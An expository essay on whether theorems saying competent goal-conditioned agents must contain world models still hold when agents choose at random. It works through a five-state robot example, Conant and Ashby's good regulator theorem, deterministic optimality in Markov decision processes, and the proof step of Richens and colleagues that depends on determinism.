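# Do theorems that competent agents must have world models hold for agents that choose at random?

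## What do the theorems claim, and why does randomness matter to them?

A world model is a description of how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions, accurate enough to predict those responses. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Others build agents that first learn a model and then plan with it. Since 2025, several theorems have shown that an agent that does well at enough different goals must have a world model, at least in the sense that anyone who knows how the agent would act can work out from that alone how its world behaves. The best known, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models*, covers only agents that never choose at random, but many real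 agents do.

### A robot with five places to stand

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a small environment in which a robot starts in the middle of a row of five places. The robot has two actions, left and right. A move to the right succeeds with probability p_R and a move to the left with probability p_L. If a move fails, the robot stays where it is. At either end, a successful move outwards returns it to the middle.

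This is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states (here the places), a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process has no reward, so nothing in it makes one place better than another. The theorems also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always go back and try again.

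A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, based on the history so far. A deterministic policy, such as "keep going right", always gives the same action for the same history and goal. A stochastic policy may spread probability over several actions, as in "toss a coin at the start to pick a direction, then keep going that way".

The agents in the theorems are goal-conditioned, meaning they have a policy for each goal they might be given. A goal is made of sub-goals, each a condition on the state or action that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The sensible choice depends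 on how likely each course is to work.

The theorems allow the agent a failure rate, written δ. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term "world model" to anything from video generators to learned simulators. In the theorems, it means only an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a bounded error. For the robot, once we know the layout, that approximation consists of estimates of p_L and p_R.

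### What a choice gives away

Suppose the robot's goal is to reach either end and be back in the middle on the next step. If it keeps going left, it will eventually reach the left end, and the step back to the middle will then succeed with probability p_L. If it keeps going right, its chance of success is p_R. No policy can have a higher chance of success than the larger of p_L and p_R. So an observer who knows that the robot is optimal can infer from its first step that the probability on that side is at least as high as on the other.

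One goal of this kind yields one comparison. Deeper goals, which ask for repeated attempts at the same move, yield finer comparisons, and with enough of them the observer can close in on the actual transition probabilities. According to the theorems, if an agent keeps its failure rate below δ on a rich enough set of goals up to some depth, its policy determines an estimate of these probabilities, and the bound on its error shrinks as the goals get deeper. The observer only has to pose goals one after another and note the agent's first action for each, without access to its internals.

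The result depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to bring about a state at the next step can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

Now suppose the robot can randomise, p_L is 0.72, p_R is 0.8, and the permitted failure rate is 5%, so the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.76, which is 95% of 0.8. A deterministic robot has to go right, because left falls short. But a robot that tosses a fair coin at the start and sticks with the result succeeds with probability 0.76, the average of the two, which just meets the standard. Its even odds would be the same if p_L and p_R were swapped. An observer who trusts the 5% figure can therefore infer that the smaller number is at least nine tenths of the larger, but not which one is larger.

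That is the trouble randomness makes. An agent can score nearly as well as a deterministic one and give away less about its world.

The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming a deterministic policy "for simplicity". *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in nearly the same words, though it certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time instead of requiring competence everywhere. In the wider field, stochastic policies are the default. Zhu defines a policy as a distribution over actions, with deterministic policies as a special case. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that stochastic policies have a long history in reinforcement learning and that widely used methods such as PPO and the Dreamer family rely on them. They are used partly because, as Cifuentes notes, they make gradients and averages easier to compute.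 Cifuentes and Nayebi have both extended the theorem to stochastic policies, each under their own conditions.

### Containing a model and using one

"Contain" is ambiguous here. Suppose an engineer who knows p_L and p_R works out the best action for every goal up to some depth and every situation the robot might meet, then loads the answers into the robot as a table. The robot only looks up rows, without predicting outcomes or weighing options. Yet an observer can recover good estimates of p_L and p_R by comparing rows, so the policy determines a world model in the full sense that the theorem requires.

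Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) similarly describes an older family of results as behavioural rather than structural. These results constrain how an agent's outputs relate to its inputs, but allow any internal machinery that produces this relation.

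*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy contains about the agent's environment. The agent maximises a single reward, using a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. With five states and two actions, there are 32 such policies. To someone who starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, each is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best rules out all but one thirty-second of the possible environments and provides exactly five bits of information. In general, the number of bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. The policy contains this information whether or not anything in the agent resembles a map. Five bits is far too little to reconstruct a table of transition probabilities,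 which is why the 2025 theorem needs an agent that can pursue many goals.

The claim has substance because the recovered model is approximately true. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's of 1954, show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues observe that one might fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that picks every action with equal probability, though behaving like that requires no knowledge. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which is why the recovered numbers approximate the real ones.

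### The good regulator

The thought that success requires a model goes back at least to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals, and determinism entered the argument there in an odd way. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system whose state varies at random and a regulator that responds to it. The state and the response together fix an outcome. A regulator counts as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how widely the outcome scatters, as small as possible. (This is a peculiar standard. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F would pass.)

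Conant and Ashby allow the regulator to randomise, then remove the randomness in two steps. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely system states, in each of which the regulator has a response that produces outcome 1. If the regulator tosses a coin in the first state between that response and one that produces outcome 3, it gets outcome 1 five times in six overall and outcome 3 otherwise, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Dropping the response that produces outcome 3 reduces the entropy to zero. More generally, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that mixes responses with different outcomes cannot be optimal.

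The second step removes random choices that don't affect the outcome. In the second state of Harwood's example, two responses lead to outcome 1, so a regulator can toss a coin between them and still keep the entropy of the outcome at zero. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex" and replace the coin toss with a fixed choice. The result is a mapping that assigns one response to each system state, which they call a model.

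The proof first removes randomness that worsens performance, then removes harmless randomness out of a preference for simplicity. Only the first step follows from the agent's success, as Conant and Ashby admit when they say that some optimal regulators are not models.

The larger objection is that what the theorem calls a "model" can be trivial. If Harwood's example had a fourth response that gave outcome 1 whatever the system did, a regulator that always made this response would be perfect and deterministic. Its behaviour would be a mapping from system states to responses, but a constant one, so it would not need to observe the system. Richens and colleagues conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a world model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, write that the 1970 paper does not strictly establish what its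 title asserts, even on its own terms. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but they grant that those beliefs may be trivial, and they consider only deterministic systems.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that Conant and Ashby let the regulator see the system's state directly. It could simply copy the state as its response and would count as a model. His repair changes the problem so that a regulator has to store something. Information now arrives in two rounds. After the first, the regulator keeps a summary of what it has seen. The second round tells it which of many possible "games" it is playing, meaning which decision problem it faces, and only then does it act. Wentworth asks for four things:

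- the regulator chooses optimally, in the sense of expected utility;
- it has to carry information from the first round to the moment of decision;
- storage is costly, so it keeps as little as optimal play allows;
- the games are varied enough that, for any two different states of knowledge about the system, at least one game calls for different play.

The result depends mostly on the last condition. If two observations justify different beliefs about the system, a regulator that stores the same summary for both will do worse than it could have in some game. Storing different summaries for observations that justify the same beliefs wastes memory. The summaries must therefore correspond one-to-one with the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to the system's states after the first round. A regulator that always stores the same summary fails if different observations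 can justify different beliefs.

This conclusion is stronger than that of the 2025 theorem because it concerns something inside the regulator, but it requires assuming exact optimality and minimal memory. The two theorems share the idea that a regulator with one task can manage with a fixed habit, while one that must be ready for many tasks has to keep the distinctions that matter for them. The role of determinism changed between 1970 and 2025. Conant and Ashby derived determinism as a conclusion, and it was itself their "model", whereas Richens and colleagues assume it from the start, and their model is something an observer computes afterwards.

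### The same goal, twice

People do not behave like the agents of the 2025 theorem. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked subjects the same questions several times, sometimes in a row and after telling them the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave differing answers.

An agent might choose at random for many reasons. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice*, study the three in their title and mention others, including mistakes, fluctuating tastes and deliberate randomising. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, starts from the standard Bayesian argument that randomising is legitimate essentially only for breaking ties, and contrasts it with rationales from game theory, experimental design and machine learning. He argues that a randomising device provably helps an agent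 with finite memory, even if the agent is ideal in every other way.

Suppose we give the robot the same goal twice, from the same place, and it goes left the first time and right the second. Four explanations matter most for the theorems. The robot may have erred, if right was better and a fault sent it left. It may be indifferent, if p_L and p_R are equal. It may be exploring, giving up a little success now to find out how reliable the left side is. Or it may be mixing strategically, because a rival blocks whichever end he expects it to visit and it gains by being hard to predict. (If the rival adapts, the robot's world also no longer has fixed probabilities.) An observer who sees only one step left and one step right cannot tell which explanation is correct. In each case, does the theorem still apply?

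## Why can an optimal agent in a Markov decision process always be deterministic?

A Markov decision process is a controlled Markov process with a reward for each action in each state, and the agent tries to maximise its expected total reward. For every stochastic policy in this setting, some deterministic policy does at least as well. This old result makes it look harmless to assume that an agent never randomises.

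### From one choice to many

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) begins with an agent that makes a single choice between two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, which averages 3. The safe action always gives 5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability w and the safe one otherwise, its expected reward is 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w. This is highest when w = 0, so the agent does best by always taking the safe action.

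The same argument works for any numbers. The expected value of a random choice is the average of the actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest of those values. So the agent loses nothing if we move all the probability onto a best action.

When there are many steps, the value of an action has to include what comes later. Suppose the process lasts ten steps. Nothing follows the tenth step, so the argument for a single choice applies there, and in each state we can replace any random choice with a best action. Once these are fixed, each action at the ninth step has a definite value, which is its immediate reward plus what the agent will earn at the tenth. We again pick a best action in each state, and continue backwards to the first step. The resulting policy is deterministic and earns at least as much as any other policy from every starting state.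 Its choices depend only on the current state and the number of steps left.

A process that never ends has no last step to start from. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, gives a two-part proof for this case.

The proof starts with any policy, including one that uses the full history and chooses at random. From a given starting state, the policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, counting later occasions less. A policy that depends only on the current state can match these frequencies by choosing each action in proportion to its frequency in that state. So memory can't increase the agent's maximum expected reward.

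The other part removes the randomness. Each state has a highest total that any memoryless policy can earn from there. Suppose the agent follows a greedy rule, always choosing an action that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted highest total of the next state. If it followed this rule for one step and then collected the highest total of the state it landed in, it would get at least the highest total of the state it started from. The same holds for any number of steps. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of the final state's total to nothing, leaving only the rewards earned by following the rule. The greedy policy therefore achieves the highest total from every state, and it can always settle on a single action in each.

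The same notes include an example in which random choices compound. At each step, an agent can stay where it is and receive 1, or leave and receive 1/2 at that step and every later one. If γ is 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and leaving at once is worth 5. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets about 5.45, well below the midpoint of 7.5, because it soon leaves. Even an agent that stays with probability 0.9 at each step gets only about 7.4. The robot with five places got the exact average of its two options because it tossed its coin only once and stuck with the result.

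*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites as standard the general theorem that, if the states are discrete and the actions finite in number, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. The usual reference is Martin Puterman's textbook, and *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) turned his proof for finite processes into one that a computer can check. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so one of them must be the best of the group from any given starting state. The theorem also establishes that a single policy is best from every starting state, which is less obvious. With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if actions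 are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and action a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, then no action is best and no policy is optimal, random or otherwise.

### Ordered goals need memory

The agents in the 2025 theorem pursue sub-goals in order rather than maximizing a sum of rewards. Suppose the robot has to visit the left end of its row and then the right end. A deterministic policy that looks only at the robot's current position always moves in the same direction from the middle, so it can never visit both ends.

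A robot can solve this problem without remembering anything by picking a direction at random at every step, because it will eventually reach the left end and then the right end. It can solve the problem much faster with memory, and it only has to remember whether it has been to the left end yet. It goes left until it gets there, then goes right.

Richens and colleagues prove a lemma that makes this work in general. In the environments they consider, for any target state there is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and eventually reaches the target with probability 1. An agent can string such policies together, remembering only which sub-goal it is working on. For more complicated goals, we can combine the environment's state with a record of the agent's progress to form the state of a larger process, in which completing the goal is rewarded. If the goal offers alternatives,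 the agent keeps a record for each, and these records stay finite because the goal depth is finite.

A more general argument also shows that randomness is unnecessary. The agent could toss every coin it might ever need before it starts, and write down the results. From then on it would follow a deterministic policy, though one that may depend on the whole history. The original random policy's chance of success is the average of these deterministic policies' chances over all possible lists of results, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the random policy. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) credits a theorem of this kind to Donald Martin. The theorem covers a single agent that sees the full state, and practically any goal defined on the history. The paper extends it to agents that see the state only partly but can remember what they have seen.

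The world-model theorems use "deterministic" in this sense, which allows memory. A deterministic robot can therefore go left from the middle and later, during the same attempt, go right from it.

The result assumes a single agent, since random strategies can beat every deterministic one in many games against an opponent. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state or remembers everything it has observed. For agents that do neither, *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that some best memoryless policy is deterministic wherever the observation identifies the state, though it may have to randomise elsewhere. The environment's probabilities must stay fixed, and there must be no constraint or reward that makes randomness itself useful. Suppose one action is worth 5 and uses two units of fuel, another is worth 3 and uses none, and the agent may use at most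 one unit on average. A deterministic agent can earn at most 3, while one that tosses a fair coin earns 4 on average. Some training methods also add a bonus for the entropy of the policy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability, and an agent that maximises reward plus bonus will generally randomise.

### "Can be" is weaker than "must be"

Even when all these premises hold, an optimal agent may randomise, but only among actions tied for the highest value. If three actions are worth 5, 5 and 3, any mixture of the first two is worth 5, and putting any probability on the third lowers the value. Belomestny and colleagues define greedy policies to allow this kind of randomising. *The Fundamental Theorem* covers all greedy policies, including the random ones.

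There is also a problem with using the result to justify the assumption in the 2025 theorem. We can ignore stochastic policies when asking how well an agent could possibly do, because for each of them there is a deterministic one at least as good. But the 2025 theorem concerns what a given agent's choices reveal about its world, and the deterministic replacement may reveal more than the original. An agent that tosses a coin between actions worth 3 and 5 doesn't need to know which is better, but whoever replaces the coin toss with the better action does, so the new policy contains a fact about the world that the old one lacked.

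### How rare are ties?

If ties are rare, an exactly optimal agent can rarely randomise. Harwood and colleagues prove that ties are rare, in a precise sense, for agents that maximise a reward depending only on the state. The reward must not be the same in every state, since otherwise every policy would be optimal.

Each possible environment can be treated as a point in a space whose coordinates are its transition probabilities. With five states and two actions, 40 of these can vary freely. Environments in which more than one deterministic memoryless policy is optimal exist, but they have measure zero in this space, so an environment drawn from the uniform distribution has probability zero of being one of them. With only two numbers, p_L and p_R, the possible pairs fill a square, and the pairs with p_L equal to p_R lie on its diagonal, which has no area.

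To prove this for the whole space, Harwood and colleagues take two different policies and treat the difference between their values as a function of the environment. For discounted reward, each value is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, with a denominator that is never zero. The difference is therefore analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

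We still need one environment in which the two policies have different values. The policies must choose different actions in at least one state. Suppose the first policy's action there always leads to the state with the highest reward, and every other action, in every state, leads to a state picked uniformly at random. The first policy then earns more, so the difference between their values is not zero everywhere. Since there are only finitely many pairs of policies, the set of environments in which any pair ties also has measure zero.

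The paper's main result, the count of bits described earlier, builds on this. For an observer with a uniform prior, the count is exactly n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions, because each of the m^n deterministic memoryless policies is optimal in an equal share of the space of environments. The shares are equal because, for any two policies, we can swap the effects of the two actions they choose in each state where they differ. This turns every environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is, and it leaves volumes unchanged. The shares overlap only at ties, which have zero volume.

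Harwood and colleagues prove the same figure for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps, with a minor condition on one-step problems, and for rewards averaged over unlimited time. It also holds for any prior that treats the actions alike. An observer who already expects certain actions to be best gains less on average. No continuous prior can raise the expected gain above this figure, because there are only m^n possible answers.

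Ties have measure zero only if every transition probability can vary independently, which is rarely true of environments that people build. In a maze or a board game, most transitions are impossible. Environments with even one impossible transition already have measure zero in the space that Harwood and colleagues use. The robot's row of five places is one of them, because the robot can't jump from one end to the other. Two equally short routes through a maze are enough to produce a tie. *The Fundamental Theorem* is therefore also correct that ties can be extremely common, and its example is an agent with two copies of the same action.

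The result also doesn't carry over to the goals of the 2025 theorem. As Harwood and colleagues point out, their framework excludes goals that require a particular sequence of states and actions. With such goals, ties can be common. Suppose the robot only has to reach the right end eventually, with no time limit. Going left first doesn't lower its chance of success, because by the lemma of Richens and colleagues it can still reach the right end with probability 1 from wherever it lands. Both first steps are optimal whatever p_L and p_R are, provided neither is zero. We can use a goal to learn about these probabilities only if the robot's choice affects its chance of achieving that goal.

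For discounted rewards on states, though, an optimal policy must be deterministic in almost every environment, because ties between actions are rare. If an optimal policy randomised, two actions would have to be equally good in some state, and there would then be two optimal deterministic policies. So Harwood and colleagues lose little by considering only deterministic policies, as long as the agent is exactly optimal. They leave stochastic and near-optimal policies to future work. These two extensions are closely connected, because an agent that can be slightly worse than optimal can also randomise. In Puterman and Chan's example, where the actions are worth 3 and 5, an optimal agent must always take the better one. An agent that may fall 10% short needs an average of only 4.5, so it can take the worse action up to a quarter of the time.

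## Where does the original proof use determinism?

Richens and colleagues have to assume that their agent is deterministic, because an agent that may fall short of optimal can choose at random. Only one step of the proof needs this assumption, the step where the observer infers a fact about the agent's world from the agent's choice.

(In the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, the paper has the title *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).)

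### A goal that forces a bet

The observer works out one transition probability at a time. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p that the robot with five places succeeds when it moves outwards from the right end, which returns it to the middle.

The robot starts in the middle. It must go to the right end and try the outward move, then return to the right end and try again, until it has made n attempts. Its first action is also a bet on how many attempts will succeed. Starting with "right" bets on at most k successes (branch a), and starting with "left" bets on more than k (branch b). The robot achieves this either-or goal only if it makes all n attempts and wins its bet. An agent with more than two actions fails if it starts with any of the others.

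With no time limit, the first action has no lasting effect apart from the bet, and the robot doesn't need a plan after that. Cifuentes shows that an agent that picks all its later actions at random has the same chance of achieving the goal, because it will eventually take the right action in the right place n times. The observer also looks only at the first action, so randomness after it does no harm here.

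Formally, the goal is a list of alternative sequences of sub-goals, and the robot has to complete one of them. There is one sequence for each possible order of successes and failures, so 20 attempts give 2^20 sequences, or about a million. A sequence begins with "right" if it contains at most k successes and "left" otherwise. Each attempt takes up two sub-goals, one for making it and one for its outcome, so n attempts plus the first action give a goal depth of 2n + 1.

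### The best chance on each branch

Each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever the robot does in between. The number of successes therefore follows the binomial distribution. The chance of at most k successes is

F = Σ C(n, r) p^r (1 − p)^(n − r),

where the sum runs over r from 0 to k and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r attempts out of n. The best possible chance on branch a is F, and on branch b it is 1 − F.

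To prove this for every environment the theorem covers, Richens and colleagues have to show that the journeys between attempts don't change the agent's best chance of success. They imagine giving the agent an extra action that takes it straight to the starting point of the next attempt. An extra action can't lower the agent's best chance. With this one, the best policy on branch a is obvious, and it succeeds with probability F. An agent without the extra action can do just as well, because it can always get back eventually using its ordinary actions. So F is also the best possible chance in the real environment.

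When k is small, "more than k" is usually the better bet. As the observer raises k, F rises, and at k = n branch a is certain to succeed. An optimal agent therefore starts on branch b and switches to branch a when F passes one half, which happens at the median number of successes. The median of a binomial distribution is within one of its mean, np. If k* is the first cut-off at which the agent takes branch a, then k*/n is an estimate of p.

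An agent that isn't optimal may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. Suppose p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2:

| k | F (branch a) | 1 − F (branch b) | Branch the agent must take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | b |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | b |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | a |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | a |

At k = 6, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.583, so the agent needs at least 80% of that, or 0.467. Branch a succeeds with probability only 0.417, so the agent must choose branch b. At k = 7, the agent needs 0.481 and branch b gives only 0.399, so it must switch to branch a. The estimate is therefore 7/20, or 0.35. This is exactly right, but partly by luck, because the estimate can only be a multiple of 1/20.

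A less reliable agent can switch at more values of k. If δ is 0.5, either branch is good enough at k = 6 and at k = 7, so the agent can switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

### From a choice to an inequality

In each row of the table, we used a known value of p to work out what an agent must do. The observer has to infer p from what the agent does.

A deterministic agent takes one branch with certainty. If it takes branch a, its chance of success is at most F. By assumption, this chance is also at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, and the best possible is at least 1 − F. So

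F ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F).

If the agent takes branch b, the same argument gives 1 − F ≥ (1 − δ)F. Rearranged, the two inequalities show that F ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) if the agent takes branch a, and F ≤ 1/(2 − δ) if it takes branch b. For δ = 0.2, these limits are about 0.444 and 0.556. The observer knows n and k, so a limit on F gives a limit on p.

This is the step that uses determinism. Suppose the agent takes branch a with probability q and branch b otherwise. Its chance of success is then at most qF + (1 − q)(1 − F), and the failure rate limits only this average. Branch a might be quite inadequate by itself, with branch b making up the difference. So an observer who sees the agent take branch a can't conclude that F ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F). Knowing q exactly doesn't restore the inequality. If q is one half, for instance, the agent's best chance is one half whatever p is. (Cifuentes repairs the step by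 asking which branch the agent favours.)

The proof also uses determinism elsewhere, but those uses are harmless. Richens and colleagues use deterministic policies to show that a success rate of F is achievable, which requires only one deterministic policy that achieves it. They also define the optimal agent as deterministic, but this doesn't change the standard for other agents, because randomising can't raise the best possible chance of success.

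### How good is the recovered model?

At the switch, the observer has two inequalities, one from the agent's choice of branch a at k* and one from its choice of branch b at k* − 1. Together they imply that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), where X is the number of successes. So k* can't lie far out in either tail of X's distribution.

To say how far, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity exceeds its mean by t or more standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + t²). The same holds for falling below the mean. It follows that k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of np. One standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), so after dividing by n we get

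error ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

In the theorem, n is the goal depth rather than the number of attempts, so the bound is √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.12, although we saw that the actual error is zero. With δ = 0.9 the bound rises to 0.34, which is nearly useless. The possible estimates then run from 0.20 to 0.50, so the bound is again too cautious. But with 2,000 attempts it falls to 0.034 even for δ = 0.9, and for every δ below 1 it shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows. So we can still estimate p as precisely as we like from an agent that achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best policy, provided that it achieves that rate on deep enough goals.

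The proof can get this much from such a poor agent because, with many attempts, the proportion of successes is almost certain to be close to p. For any cut-off that isn't near np, one branch therefore nearly always wins and the other nearly always loses. A deterministic agent that picks the losing branch almost never succeeds, which is too rarely even when δ is 0.9. It can't randomize between the branches, so it has to pick the one that nearly always wins.

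For agents close to optimal, Richens and colleagues use the normal approximation to the binomial to derive a sharper result. The error has one part that scales as δ/√n and another that scales as 1/n, so for an exactly optimal agent it falls much faster than the general bound. For this result they estimate p as (k* − ½)/n, which would give 0.325 in our example.

Rare transitions are harder to recover. With 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the agent has to take branch a even at k = 0 if p is below about 0.029, because zero successes is then by far the most likely result. The observer therefore estimates every such probability as zero. The absolute error is small, but the observer treats a transition that happens once in 40 attempts as impossible. Its estimates are exact for transitions that are impossible or certain.

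As stated, the theorem requires the agent to meet the standard on every goal up to the given depth. Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The proof needs far fewer goals, about one per cut-off for each transition the observer wants to know.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried the method on trained agents, using simpler goals in which the agent chooses which unbroken run to try for. It might choose between 20 failures in a row and k successes in a row, which have best chances of (1 − p)^20 and p^k. If p = 0.35, an optimal agent prefers the successes up to k = 8 and the failures from k = 9. The observer assumes the chances are equal at k = 8.5 and solves p^8.5 = (1 − p)^20, which gives about 0.356. Near the switch, each run has a chance of only roughly one in 5,000, but the agent still has to choose well because its failure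 rate is relative to the best possible policy.

Such a goal lists two sequences instead of a million. Cifuentes later proved that goals with two sequences are enough to recover the transition probabilities from a deterministic agent with δ below one half, and that the error falls at least as fast as (log n)/n.

The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated probabilities and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from records of between 500 and 10,000 steps, generated by a policy that chose actions completely at random. There were ten agents for each record length. Each agent built its own model of the environment and took whichever bet was better according to that model. The observer could see the bets but not the models.

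Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues measured this by the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. The observer's average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem's bound.

Giving the same agent deeper goals helped much less. For agents trained on 500 steps, the mean error was 0.171 with goals of depth 10 and still 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For those trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, with nearly all of the improvement coming by depth 100. We should expect this if the observer is recovering the agent's own model, including its mistakes. The most experienced agents had 20 times as much data as the least experienced, and their error at depth 600 was a fifth as large. With 20 times the data, the error of an estimated frequency normally falls by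 a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

The agents didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. At every level of training and every depth, they failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for using the method on real agents, which will rarely be competent at everything.

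The experiment is weaker evidence that competent agents must have models, because the experimenters built a model into every agent. It also provides little evidence about random choice, because the agents placed their bets deterministically and only the training data contained random behaviour.

### Why one-step goals reveal so little

The general bound divides by zero at a goal depth of 1, so Richens and colleagues need a separate proof of the result mentioned earlier, that an agent with only one-step goals does not need a world model.

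A one-step goal requires the agent to be in one of a given set of states at the next step. To be optimal, the agent only has to choose the action most likely to get it there. A table can list the best action for each current state and set of target states.

The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every action is then tied for best, so any table is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. No table can therefore rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a single transition probability.

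An observer learns from the table only that the chosen action is at least as likely to work as the others. The chances could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1, because choices on one-step goals only compare one unknown number with another. In an either-or goal, both branches depend on the same p, and choosing between F and 1 − F amounts to comparing F with one half. Since one half is a known number, the observer can use these choices to get from rankings to actual probabilities.

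### The earlier causal theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a similar theorem about agents that have a single objective but must cope with changes to their environment. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases, one of which may cause the other. The doctor then learns that a new treatment has removed one of the diseases from the population, and has to adjust.

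The theorem is that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of a certain broad kind, then in almost all environments its decisions determine a causal model. This model covers every variable that affects how well the agent does, and specifies which of them cause which and with what probabilities. If the agent may lose a small amount of expected utility, δ, the model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links.

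The observer's method resembles raising the cut-off k. The observer finds two changes that call for different decisions, applies one with probability w and the other with probability 1 − w, and varies w until the agent's decision switches. The value of w at the switch shows how much better one decision is than the other. Since the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, they can use this difference to work out the probabilities behind it.

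Richens and Everitt define a policy as a probability distribution over decisions, so they don't assume that the agent is deterministic. For exactly optimal agents, they prove that after any given change, almost all environments have only one best decision, so the agent has no ties to randomise between. Their algorithm would work even if there were ties, because it checks every decision to which the policy gives a positive probability.

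When the agent is allowed to be slightly worse than optimal, the original proof assumes that the policy returns a single decision, which has to meet the bound on lost utility. A stochastic policy can meet the bound on average while sometimes making a decision that doesn't. Suppose the agent always gives each of two decisions at least a 1% chance. It loses very little utility by doing this. But the algorithm looks for cases in which every decision the agent might make is best under one of the two changes. It would never find any, so its estimate would be meaningless.

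This gap in the proof is not a counterexample to the theorem. When there are two possible decisions, the observer could look at the more probable one instead. The agent makes that decision at least half the time, so if it is the worse of the two, it is worse by at most 2δ. The original argument would then work with 2δ in place of δ.

The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision affects the outcome directly, without changing the environment. These include classification but not the controlled Markov processes of the 2025 theorem. Richens and Everitt expected that they could lift this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation".

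Richens and Everitt did include random choice in their simulations. They generated 1,000 environments with two hidden variables and two possible decisions, and whenever the worse decision was within the permitted loss, the agent picked between the two at random. Even when the permitted loss was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the observer identified the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments. But each decision the agent could make was within the permitted loss on its own, so any one of them gave the observer a valid inequality.

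## Does the theorem survive when the agent may randomise?

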